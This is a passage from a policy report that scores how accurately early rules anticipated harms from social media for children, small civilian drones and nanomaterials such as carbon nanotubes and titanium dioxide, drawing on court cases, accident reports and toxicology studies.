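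Two weeks later Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the company agreed to cap children's daily time on its apps, stop notifications during school hours and check ages more thoroughly. The states had also accused Meta of routinely collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, a practice Congress had restricted in 1998.

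A second Los Angeles trial never reached a jury because TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap had settled with the two teenage plaintiffs on confidential terms by 2 November, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). Later that month, *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that YouTube was close to a deal with school districts. These settlements are weak evidence of harm, because a company may pay just to avoid the risk of a hostile jury. In the states' case, the penalty could in theory have reached $1.4 trillion.

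The other harms have clearer victims.

- **Sexual extortion.** Criminals pose as girls, persuade teenage boys to send nude pictures and then demand money. Between October 2021 and March 2023 US authorities received over 13,000 reports of such extortion of minors and linked it to at least 20 suicides. Bryan's worry about strangers finding children online anticipated part of this, but most victims are too old for the 1998 Act to protect.
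- **Fraud.** Victims of internet crime reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, most of it from fraud.
- **Disinformation.** In 2018 false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed more than 20 people. It is much less clear how often online falsehoods change elections.

### Does social media harm adolescents?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. Critics reply that the evidence is mostly correlational, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). In 2023 a committee of the US National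 Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population.

Some of the best evidence that social media causes harm comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Students did not choose when Facebook reached their college, so unhappy students could not have caused the pattern. The finding may not apply to children or to newer platforms, because the students were adults and Facebook in 2005 had no endless video feed.

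A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose social media lowers the well-being of 5% of teenagers by one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to the bottom sixth, and does nothing to the rest. The average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, which most survey researchers would consider negligible, but in a country with 20 million teenagers, a million would be badly affected. A jury could therefore be right that an app harmed one young woman even if the critics are right that the average effect is small.

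Studies of individuals can also miss group effects. A teenager who quits social media alone loses touch with friends who stay, which would not happen if the whole class quit together. A national age limit could test for such effects if children complied.

### Age limits

Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that more than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions by October 2026, but only seven had put a ban into effect. The European Commission has proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban under-13s and restrict under-15s across the EU. Malaysia postponed its ban to January 2027 after companies declined to check users' identity documents.

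In the first months of the Australian ban, more than 80% of under-16s kept using social media accounts. Easier methods worked, such as drawing on a moustache to fool the age check, so only 7% of children there said they had used a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Because so many children stayed, the ban has not yet shown whether leaving social media together would help.

### Why the data rules outlasted the content rule

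The US Communications Decency Act's ban on indecent content lasted sixteen months, while the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 is still in force and the principles of the 1995 Data Protection Directive are still EU law. All three forecasts were accurate, so foresight had little to do with the difference. A ban on content requires officials to decide which speech is acceptable, and American courts are strict about such decisions, whereas a data rule controls what a company may do with a record regardless of its content.

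The data rules were also easier to update. Congress left the details of the 1998 Act to the FTC, which extended it in 2013 to cover location, photographs and the identifiers that track people across websites. In 2025 the agency began to require separate consent before companies share children's data with most third parties. The Communications Decency Act had no such mechanism, and in 1997 the justices criticized its bans because no agency familiar with the medium had evaluated them. The encryption limits became outdated fastest because they relied on a fixed key length. Breaking a 512-bit key was a nuisance in 1995, but in 2015 it cost only about $100.

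The pattern has exceptions. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, as a limit on speech, a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages, although it had rejected a broader version of that idea in 1997. Broad content rules still fail. In *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*, Calvert (2026) welcomes a July ruling that blocked another Texas law, which would have made platforms monitor and filter what minors see.

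Rules on design fall somewhere between rules on data and rules on content. Calvert (2026) argues in *Lessons from New Mexico* that judges who order design changes are interfering with services whose business is speech. This objection is strong against an order about which posts to show, but weak against a time limit or a ban on notifications during school hours.

Lasting a long time is also different from working. The data rules survived while companies built the largest collections of personal records in history.

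### Scoring the internet laws

| Feared harm | Rule | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent material reaches children | Communications Decency Act | Hit | Most American teenagers have seen pornography online |
| Companies exploit young children's data | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Hit | YouTube tracked viewers of children's channels to target advertising |
| Strangers use what children post to reach them | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Hit | Adults contacted children through Musical.ly |
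| Criminals and spies escape wiretaps | Encryption export limits | Hit | Police have met wiretaps they could not read, though much later than officials expected |
| Organisations reuse personal records to profile people | Data Protection Directive | Hit | Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target voters |

All five harms that the rule-makers feared occurred, a hit rate of 100%. They missed addictive design, fraud, disinformation and the flaws left by weakened encryption, so they had feared five of the nine harms that occurred, a coverage of 56%. Coverage would be 50% if the two fears about companies' use of data were counted as one, or 63% if addictive design were left out because the evidence is disputed.

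The perfect hit rate is less impressive than it looks. Most of the harms lawmakers feared were already happening on a small scale, which made them easier to predict than new kinds of harm. The rules also prevented little, so few correct fears looked mistaken because a rule had stopped the harm. Parson's suggestion that harms driven by behaviour are hard to predict is only partly right. Officials correctly predicted what advertisers and criminals would do because their motives were familiar, but they did not foresee businesses that earn more the longer a child keeps scrolling. Fraud was familiar too, but lawmakers left it to ordinary criminal law.

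## Did drones do the damage that early drone rules feared?

Small civilian drones are remote-controlled aircraft, usually with four rotors and a camera. Cheap models became popular in the early 2010s, and American lawmakers began writing rules before many people owned one. Federal officials worried mainly about accidents, and state legislators worried about spying. Both harms occurred on a modest scale, but the rules did little about people using drones to supply prisoners or drop explosives.

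### The first American rules

In February 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, to bring civilian drones into the national airspace. The same law barred the agency from writing new rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew within their sight and under a club-style safety code.

The FAA's main rule for small drones followed in June 2016. It covered commercial and government flights by drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). Operators had to pass a test, keep the drone within sight, fly by day and stay below 400 feet in most places. They also had to give way to all other aircraft and avoid flying over bystanders. The FAA's two main reasons were that an operator on the ground might fail to see an approaching aircraft and that an out-of-control drone might hit someone.

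The federal government left drone privacy to the states. In 2013, states including Florida, Idaho, Illinois, Montana, Oregon and Tennessee passed laws that generally required police to get a warrant before gathering evidence with a drone. Idaho and Texas also restricted filming by private individuals. Few police forces had drones at the time, so these rules were anticipatory.

Since 2023 most drones have also had to broadcast their identity and position, so that police can find the operator. Claims Journal's *Report of Drone Strike on News Chopper Reveals Other Incidents* (2020) describes the rule as partly meant to lower the risk of mid-air collisions. The FAA finished it in 2021, after drone reports had shut a major airport and smugglers had flown drugs into prisons, so it was a reaction to those harms.

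### Sightings and confirmed collisions

Hallemann (2015) reported in *Study Reports 327 'Close Encounters' Between Planes and Drones* that no drone had hit a manned aircraft in the United States by December 2015. The 2016 rule therefore came before the collisions it was meant to prevent.

Pilots reported 601 drone sightings from April to June 2026, up from 320 in the previous three months (Magill 2026, *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*). Most of that rise is seasonal, because people fly drones more in warm weather. Between the last quarter of 2019 and the same quarter of 2025, reports to the FAA fell 20%, from 382 to 304.

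Reports of drone sightings are poor evidence of danger. FAA officials told Congress's auditors that they could not verify a drone in most of the 6,000 or more sightings since 2014, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*. On 29 June 2026, a JetBlue pilot approaching New York at 3,000 feet told controllers that a drone had hit the plane "right above the cockpit", but inspectors found no mark on the plane (Insurance Journal, 2026). Commercial UAV News attributes most sightings to birds, balloons and optical illusions. As a drone trade publication, it has an interest in saying so, but the JetBlue inspection supports its claim.

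Sightings can also miss real drones. The man who caused the first confirmed American collision did not know about it until investigators contacted him.

The confirmed strikes are few, and none of these four killed anyone.

- **Army helicopter, New York, September 2017.** NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, from the US accident investigators, describes a hobbyist who flew a DJI Phantom 4 about 2.5 miles away, far out of sight, and watched only a map on a tablet. It hit a Black Hawk at about 300 feet and left a 1.5-inch dent in a rotor blade.
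- **Hot-air balloon, Idaho, 2018.** An amateur flew a drone into the balloon. An investigator told AOPA, a pilots' association, that the list of things the operator did not understand was "quite long".
- **Helicopter, Daytona Beach, end of 2023.** A drone on a mapping job hit a small helicopter and caused minor damage. The operator had permission to fly but went outside its terms.
- **Firefighting plane, Los Angeles, January 2025.** Peter Akemann sent a drone more than 1.5 miles to look at a wildfire and lost sight of it. It tore a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the wing of a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on fires, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The plane was out of action for five days in the middle of the disaster, and a judge sent Akemann to prison for 14 days.

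Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Drone Database* includes just over 20 suspected and confirmed collisions worldwide. In one, a Boeing 737 landing in Buenos Aires suffered minor damage.

### How dangerous is a collision?

In 2017 a group of universities working for the FAA simulated drone collisions with aircraft and found that a drone does more structural damage than a bird of the same weight, because its motors, battery and camera are hard and do not break up as a bird does. In 2018 engineers at the University of Dayton fired a 2.1-pound drone at the wing of a small plane at 238 miles an hour. The drone went through the front edge and damaged the main spar, the beam that carries the wing's load.

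DJI, which made the drone, complained that the test speed was unrealistic. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the same drone would carry only 40% as much at 150 miles an hour. But the hazard is still real, as the hole in the Super Scooper shows.

The economists Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond made the strongest early argument that regulators were exaggerating the risk. In early 2016 they used bird-strike records to estimate that a 2 kg drone would damage an aircraft no more than once in 1.87 million years of flying. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) cites FAA forecasts that imply a fleet of roughly 2.9 million American drones. On the generous assumption that this many drones each flew 50 hours a year for the past ten years, they would have flown for about 165,000 years in total. The estimate would then give a 9% chance of even one damaging collision, but there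 have been at least three.

The economists were therefore too optimistic by a factor of 30 or more. One likely reason is that people fly drones where aircraft fly low, such as near wildfires. But the economists were right that damage would be rare. Birds still look more dangerous than drones. According to CBS News' *Deadly New York helicopter crash in Hudson River* (2026), a bird strike most likely caused the helicopter crash that killed six people in New York in April 2025.

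### Did the flight limits prevent crashes?

The line-of-sight limit has the best evidence behind it. The operators in New York and Los Angeles had both lost sight of their drones, and the NTSB named the deliberate flight out of sight as the cause of the New York collision. The height limit would not have prevented that collision, since the drone was below 400 feet. But we cannot work out from two accidents how many others the line-of-sight limit prevented. For that we would need to know how many drones fly out of sight without hitting anything.

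The rules were also weakest for hobbyists, who posed the highest risk. The New York operator was a hobbyist, and an exemption Congress granted in 2012 let him fly without training or a test. Congress removed the exemption in 2018.

Some limits were probably stricter than necessary. In 2021 the FAA let trained operators fly at night without special permission if their drones had flashing lights visible for three miles. The lower count of autumn sightings in 2025 does not suggest that this change made flying more dangerous, although the lights replaced special permission as a safeguard.

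The FAA has loosened the line-of-sight limit more cautiously. By December 2025 it had granted over 1,000 waivers to operators who could show how they would detect other aircraft. Most of these operators rely on a receiver that picks up the position signals aircraft broadcast, but some gliders, crop dusters and helicopters don't broadcast any.

A proposed rule would replace these case-by-case waivers with general standards. Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule could transform emergency response, inspection and delivery if the FAA gets the safety design right. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House has been reviewing the final version since July and that the legal deadline is 7 December 2026.

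The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way. Under the 2016 rule, drones yield to all other aircraft. The proposal would make manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most crowded areas. The New York collision is a good argument against this change, because pilots cannot reliably give way to a drone 13 inches across. The helicopter pilot saw the drone and reacted immediately but did not have time to avoid it.

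Relaxing the gene-splicing rules tested whether they had been preventing harm. Relaxing the drone limit will be a weaker test of whether it prevented collisions, because the new rule adds other safeguards and traffic will grow at the same time.

### Injuries on the ground

Falling and runaway drones have hurt people, as the FAA expected. In 2015 a drone struck a building during a parade in Seattle and fell on a woman, knocking her unconscious. The same year a toddler in England lost an eye to a propeller when a family friend lost control of his drone. In December 2024 drones from a holiday light show in Orlando flew off course, and one hit a seven-year-old boy so hard that he needed heart surgery.

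Researchers estimated from hospital records that American emergency departments treated roughly 4,000 drone injuries between 2015 and 2020. Most were cuts, often to the fingers, so many of the injured were probably handling the drones. The ban on flying over bystanders may have kept serious injuries rare. The FAA relaxed it in 2021, mainly for light drones, but there is no good count of bystander injuries before and after the change.

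### Police and neighbours

More than 1,500 American police and emergency agencies had drones by 2020. In 2023 New York police announced that they would fly drones over back-garden parties that neighbours complained about during a holiday weekend. In Michigan, a township in a dispute with a family over scrap cars hired a drone operator to photograph the family's land without a warrant. In 2024 the state's highest court let the township use the pictures because the case was civil.

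Neither New York nor Michigan had a drone warrant law like Florida's. We would expect this if the warrant laws work, but a few cases that reached the news or the courts are not enough to show that they do. Some states have also loosened their laws. Florida made an exception in 2021 for watching crowds of 50 or more, and Illinois made one for public events in 2023, after a gunman killed seven people at a parade.

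Spying by private individuals is harder to measure. British police forces recorded 3,456 drone incidents in 2016, up from 283 in 2014, but the total includes smuggling and near misses as well as complaints about snooping neighbours. In Utah in 2017, prosecutors charged a couple with using a drone to film people through their windows. Such spying did happen, though nothing suggests that it became common.

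### Airports, prisons and weapons

In December 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick Airport for 30 hours, disrupting 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers. Police collected 129 sightings, 109 from witnesses they considered credible, but LBC (2019) reported that police closed the case without charging anyone. In September 2025, Copenhagen's airport shut for several hours, affecting about 20,000 passengers, and Denmark's prime minister called the incident a serious attack on the country's infrastructure. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) reported in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* that after nine months, police could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been there. The Danish armed forces concluded, however, that drones had flown over military bases in September 2025.

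Airports that could not quickly tell a drone from a light in the sky had to close for both, so passengers lost their flights whether or not there were any drones. Closures over feared collisions have so far disrupted far more journeys than collisions have.

The evidence on smuggling is much clearer. In July 2015 a drone dropped drugs into an Ohio prison yard, which set off a fight. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. In 2024 the state of Georgia announced 150 arrests and the seizure of 87 drones in a single smuggling investigation.

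Small drones have also become weapons. The Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought models in Iraq by 2017. In January 2025 short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine than any other weapon, according to UN monitors. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Tennessee and accused him of planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation.

Congress had given such dangers some attention. In the 2012 law, it asked the government to determine which drones would not threaten national security, and in 2016 officials concluded that flights under the new rule would not. That conclusion was reasonable for operators who follow the rule, but it did not address people who had no intention of following it.

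### The laws on stopping drones

Until recently, a prison guard who saw a drone carrying drugs over the wall could do little to stop it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and jamming its radio signal is usually illegal too. From 2018 the Justice and Homeland Security departments had the power to stop threatening drones, but state and local police did not.

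The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, extended these powers to state and local police and prison agencies. A federal rule took effect in July 2026, midway through the football World Cup. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that the authorities had recorded more than 600 drone incursions at the tournament's American venues by 20 June.

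Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that officers can qualify online to detect drones and warn their operators, but need hands-on FBI training before they may disable or seize one. Agencies must tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a system that disables drones, or as soon as they practically can. They must also delete intercepted communications within 180 days, with some exceptions. The Act responds to harms that had already occurred, but these safeguards are meant to prevent new ones, namely interference with aircraft and police eavesdropping. It is too early to tell how accurately regulators foresaw these new harms.

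### Scoring the drone rules

| Feared harm | Rule | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide with aircraft | FAA rule of 2016 | Hit | At least three strikes damaged aircraft, though nobody died |
| Drones injure people on the ground | FAA rule of 2016 | Hit | Serious injuries in Seattle and Orlando |
| Officials watch people without a warrant | State laws from 2013 | Hit | Warrantless flights over homes in states without such laws |
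| Private individuals spy on people | Idaho and Texas laws of 2013 | Hit | Criminal charges and complaints, on a small scale |

All four harms that the rule-makers feared occurred, a hit rate of 100%. They missed airport closures, prison smuggling and the use of drones as weapons, so they had feared four of the seven harms that occurred, a coverage of 57%. Counting a fatal collision as a separate fear would lower the hit rate to 80%. That fear would be unresolved, because the hazard is real and nobody knows how far the limits explain why no fatal collision has happened. Coverage would rise to 67% if weapons were left out, on the grounds that no aviation rule could have stopped armies and terrorists from using drones as weapons.

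The results fit Parson's view that harms with familiar causes are easier to predict. Pilots already knew about bird strikes, and the public already knew about police helicopters. Smuggling and attacks were not hard to imagine either, but regulators who write rules in advance often overlook deliberate misuse. The FAA wrote its 2016 rule mainly for operators who might make mistakes.

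## Were nanomaterials as dangerous as regulators feared?

A nanomaterial is a material with structures about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Nanomaterials can be made of ordinary substances. Many sunscreens contain nanoparticles of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and manufacturers add carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into cylinders, to plastics and batteries.

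Small size can change how toxic a substance is, because chemical reactions happen at surfaces. A 1 cm cube has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. Cut into 10-nanometre cubes, the same material has a surface area of 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts. Fine particles also travel deep into the lungs. The cells that clear debris there cannot swallow fibres longer than themselves. They keep trying and leak chemicals that inflame the surrounding tissue, which is how scientists think asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen.

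### Grey goo

The best-known fear about nanotechnology was that microscopic machines able to copy themselves could consume the living world, not that nanomaterials could harm the lungs. The engineer Eric Drexler warned of such runaway copying in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and in 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the "grey goo" scenario to a wide audience in *Wired*.

The British government then asked the national academies of science and engineering to study the field. Their report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. It treated manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as the urgent problem. It recommended that until scientists knew more, industry should avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible, and regulators should treat them as new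 chemicals even when the same substance was already on sale in larger pieces.

Regulators followed the academies in this. None of the rules described below gave grey goo as a reason, so it has no score here.

Some philosophers thought the speculation was harmful anyway. Alfred Nordmann argued in 2007 that ethicists kept treating hypothetical developments as problems to deal with now, which wasted attention that real problems needed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Lazar recalls a related complaint from the same period, that ethicists who warned about nanotechnology's future powers were helping to advertise it. Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that ethicists who study only likely developments may neglect unlikely ones with terrible consequences. Nordmann may have been right about the ethicists, but the speculation doesn't seem to have distracted regulators.

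### Rules for particles

Berkeley, California, passed the first local law on nanoparticles in the United States, which took effect on 15 December 2006, according to Arnold & Porter's *City of Berkeley's Ordinance Regulating Nanotechnology Raises Key Issues* (2006). The law requires anyone who makes or uses manufactured nanoparticles to tell the city what they know about the particles' toxicity and how they will handle, contain and dispose of them. The Los Angeles Times' *City of Berkeley wants to monitor nanotechnology* reported that the city knew of no local businesses working directly with nanomaterials, and that the national laboratory there was exempt. The requirement remains in the City of Berkeley's *Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 15.12, Hazardous Materials and Waste Management* (2024).

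Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered copying Berkeley's ordinance but decided against it. Matthias (2010) explains in *Regulation of Nanotechnology in California and Cambridge, Massachusetts* that the city's advisers recommended no ordinance because there were too few health data and no agreed safety practices. They instead suggested an inventory of local facilities and technical help for firms. Berkeley had responded to the same lack of knowledge by requiring firms to disclose what they knew.

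EPA had more power over nanomaterials than a city did. US law requires a company to notify the agency before making a new chemical, and the agency has reviewed more than 160 such notices for nanomaterials since 2005. It usually negotiates an order with the company that limits how the substance is used. It can then issue a "significant new use rule", which requires other firms to give 90 days' notice before using the substance outside those limits.

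The Federal Register's *Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes and Single-Walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rules* (2010) applied this method to two nanotubes. EPA mainly feared that workers who inhaled them could develop lung damage, fibrosis (scarring) and cancer. It also cited gill and liver injuries in fish at 100 parts per billion. The rule covered foreseeable releases to water and protective equipment against dust, and it capped production until someone had submitted a 90-day inhalation study. Nanotubes already embedded in hardened plastic were exempt because they give off little dust. The rule applied only to the two products the companies had submitted, since EPA may treat nanotubes from different factories as different chemicals.

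In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace hazard research agency, recommended that workers breathe no more than 1 microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre of air, averaged over a shift. It chose that level because its method could not reliably measure less. The legal limit for carbon black, a sooty carbon powder, is 3,500 times higher. The NIOSH limit has no legal force, so it isn't an advance rule.

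The European Union focused on consumers. Since 2013, cosmetics companies have had to put "(nano)" after the names of nanomaterials on ingredient labels and, for many of them, notify the European Commission six months before sale. Food labels have carried the same word since 2014, and new nanomaterials in food need approval.

### The asbestos comparison

*Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity* (Poland, Duffin and Kinloch, May 2008) reported the most influential experiment. The researchers injected mice in the abdomen with 50 micrograms of long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or carbon black. They chose this site because the abdominal lining resembles the chest lining, where most mesotheliomas start. Within a week, long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas (clumps of immune cells around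 material the body cannot remove), much as long asbestos fibres did. The short and tangled nanotubes caused little reaction.

The experiment tested for a hazard but did not measure how much exposure people would face. Scaled crudely by body weight, the injected dose corresponds to about 140 milligrams in a person. A worker who breathes 10 cubic metres of air per shift at the NIOSH limit takes in 10 micrograms, and would need about 58 years to inhale that dose, most of which would never reach the chest lining. At 100 times the limit, it would take about seven months. The experiment also followed the mice for only a week after the injection, so it could not show whether the inflammation would turn into cancer.

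Other researchers looked for the cancers, and *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* compares their early results. Takagi and colleagues found mesotheliomas in mice, but they used 60 times Poland's dose and animals bred to be prone to tumours. Sakamoto and colleagues found mesotheliomas in ordinary rats after 40 weeks. Muller and colleagues found none after two years, even at 20 milligrams per rat. But their tubes were shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre, and Poland's results suggested that short tubes would be less dangerous.

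*The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* (Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues, 2014) later reported a much larger experiment, which followed 500 rats for two years after a single injection. All four types of nanotube caused mesotheliomas, and the straighter types caused more of them, sooner.

In October 2014, 21 experts met at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization. They classified one type of long, stiff carbon nanotube, MWCNT-7, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" because it had caused mesotheliomas in rats and mice. They concluded that they could not classify any other nanotube, and they had no data on cancer in people. Part of the difficulty, according to Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment (2018), is that nanotubes vary widely in length, diameter,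 contamination and surface treatment, so a result for one type is weak evidence about another.

Stronger evidence came two years later, when Kasai and colleagues exposed rats to MWCNT-7 by inhalation, as workers would be exposed. After two years, lung cancer was more common in rats breathing 200 micrograms per cubic metre or above than in rats breathing clean air, but none of the exposed rats at those levels had mesothelioma. The NIOSH limit is 200 times lower, at 1 microgram per cubic metre. At 20 micrograms, tumours were no more common than in clean air.

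Regulators have since grown more worried. In 2019 IARC's advisers made multi-walled nanotubes a high priority for re-evaluation, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, though the upcoming meetings that IARC (2026) announced in July cover cannabis smoking, lead and cadmium. National Law Review's *RAC Adopts Opinion on Harmonized Classification* reports that the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee went further in 2022, backing a German proposal to label certain multi-walled nanotubes as substances that may cause cancer when inhaled.

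### Have nanomaterials made anyone ill?

Studies of exposed workers are small and have found early biological changes rather than disease. Workers at a Korean nanotube factory had normal lung function and blood tests, but their breath contained more by-products of oxidative damage than that of office staff (Lee et al., 2015). Exposed Russian workers had higher levels of proteins linked to lung scarring in their sputum (Fatkhutdinova et al., 2016). These results fit the animal experiments, though nobody knows whether such changes lead to illness.

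In March 2006 nearly 100 Germans had trouble breathing after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The manufacturer withdrew the spray within days, and campaigners called for a halt to nanotechnology research. German officials later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and that the "Nano" in its name referred to the thin film it left on the tiles.

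In the second, more serious report, from 2009, Song, Li and Du described seven women from a Chinese print shop who developed severe lung disease after 5 to 13 months of spraying a plastic paste onto boards. Two of them died. The doctors found particles about 30 nanometres across in the paste and in the women's lungs. But nobody had measured the women's exposure, the paste gave off fumes when heated, and the room's ventilation had failed months earlier. The particles may have contributed, but the chemicals could have caused the disease on their own.

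Clearer evidence comes from a single patient, a 26-year-old chemist described by Journeay and Goldman in 2014. She developed a nickel allergy after weighing out nickel nanoparticles on an open bench without protection, and her skin then reacted to her earrings and belt buckle. Nickel commonly causes allergies in larger pieces too, so the hazard was already familiar, but nanoparticles are easier to inhale.

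### Titanium dioxide on skin, in food and in dust

Titanium dioxide shows that the answer depends on how particles enter the body. In 2007 the European Commission's scientific committee on consumer products worried that nanoparticles in cosmetics might pass through damaged skin. By 2013 its successor had concluded that titanium dioxide nanoparticles in sunscreen posed no risk when applied to healthy or sunburnt skin. It made an exception for sprays, because people might inhale them.

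The food additive E171 is titanium dioxide, which whitens sweets, icing and chewing gum. Up to half of its particles are nano-sized. In 2017 French researchers reported that rats given E171 in their drinking water for 100 days had early precancerous growths in the colon, and France suspended the additive from 2020. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider E171 safe because it could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. The EU banned the additive in food in 2022, with a transition period that ended that August, but still allows it in medicines.

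Other authorities reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. Health Canada found no conclusive evidence in 2022 that the additive endangers people, and the expert committee that advises the UN on food additives reached a similar view in 2023, partly because the gut absorbs very little of it. The dispute is mostly about who carries the burden of proof. The EU asks whether scientists can exclude damage to DNA, which is hard for a mixture of particle sizes that laboratories struggle to test. Such a strict standard is perhaps easiest to justify for a decades-old additive whose only benefit is a whiter colour, since consumers lose very little without it.

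In 2020 the European Commission classified some fine titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled, largely because rats that breathed high concentrations of the dust in a 1995 experiment had developed lung tumours. Industry objected that almost any insoluble dust causes tumours in rats once their lungs can no longer clear it, and that the experiment therefore showed the effect of overloaded lungs rather than a property of titanium dioxide.

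The main question in the case was whether the rats' lungs had been overloaded. The risk committee had calculated the volume of dust in the lungs from the density of solid titanium dioxide. But the particles clump together with air between them, and if a clump is half air, the same weight of dust fills twice the space. The EU's General Court annulled the label in 2022 because of this error. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals by France and the Commission, agreeing that the committee had not considered everything relevant to the overload calculation.

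The judges ruled on the committee's reasoning, not on whether the dust was harmless, but the best human evidence is fairly reassuring. Boffetta and colleagues (2004) followed about 15,000 workers in European titanium dioxide factories and found that deaths from lung cancer did not rise with exposure. The ruling doesn't affect the food ban, which concerns swallowed particles and possible damage to DNA.

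### Why the question is still open

Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person first inhales asbestos. Companies began making nanotubes in large quantities in the mid-2000s, so workers who started making them in 2006 are only now reaching the 20-year mark.

Few people were exposed in the early years. Schubauer-Berigan and colleagues (2011) counted at least 375 American workers at companies making nanotubes and similar carbon materials. If the work gave one in 1,000 of them a fatal cancer, a risk that US regulators would normally consider serious, researchers who followed all 375 until death would still have a 69% chance of seeing no cases. By the statistical rule of three, finding no cases would only show with 95% confidence that the risk was below about 0.8%.

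The warnings may have changed what companies made. Batteries, now a major use, mostly contain thin, flexible nanotubes that tangle easily, unlike the stiff MWCNT-7. But manufacturers have good commercial reasons to prefer the thin tubes, and nobody has shown how much the fear of another asbestos influenced the choice. The thin tubes may not be safer. When Saleh and colleagues (2020) put nanotubes directly into rats' windpipes, a short, thin type caused more tumours than either a long, stiff type or asbestos.

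Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired the US government's working group on the health effects of nanotechnology, thinks that early action helped the field succeed. In an essay for The Conversation urging the AI industry to follow the same example, he and a co-author credit partnerships, shared standards and the inclusion of critics who were not nanotechnology experts. They point out that researchers faced protests and even bombs in the early 2000s. Their argument plausibly explains why the public did not reject nanotechnology as many Europeans had rejected GM food. It is weaker evidence that the precautions prevented disease, because a mild hazard or low exposure would also have left little recorded harm, and because Maynard helped to run the effort.

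Battery factories are now a larger test of whether nanomaterials are as dangerous as regulators feared. *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a rule published in July that requires companies to notify EPA before using a particular nanotube as anything other than a battery additive. Until a site has measured its air, workers there need respirators that cut what they inhale at least 1,000-fold, or 50-fold at certain sites, and the label must warn of cancer.

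### Scoring the nanomaterial rules

| Feared harm | Rule | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotubes scar workers' lungs | EPA rule of 2010 | Unresolved | Clear damage in rodents and early warning signs in workers, but no confirmed disease |
| Nanotubes give workers cancer | EPA rule of 2010 | Unresolved | Inhaled MWCNT-7 causes lung cancer in rats, and human cases could take decades to appear |
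| Nanotubes injure fish | EPA rule of 2010 | Unresolved | Injuries in the laboratory, but little evidence from rivers and lakes |
| Nanoparticles in cosmetics pass through the skin | EU cosmetics rules | False alarm | Sunscreen particles pose no risk even on sunburnt skin |
| Titanium dioxide in food damages DNA | EU ban of 2022 | Unresolved | Authorities disagree about the same evidence |
| Titanium dioxide dust causes cancer | EU label of 2020, since annulled | Unresolved | Tumours in rats breathing heavy dust, but no rise with exposure in factory workers |

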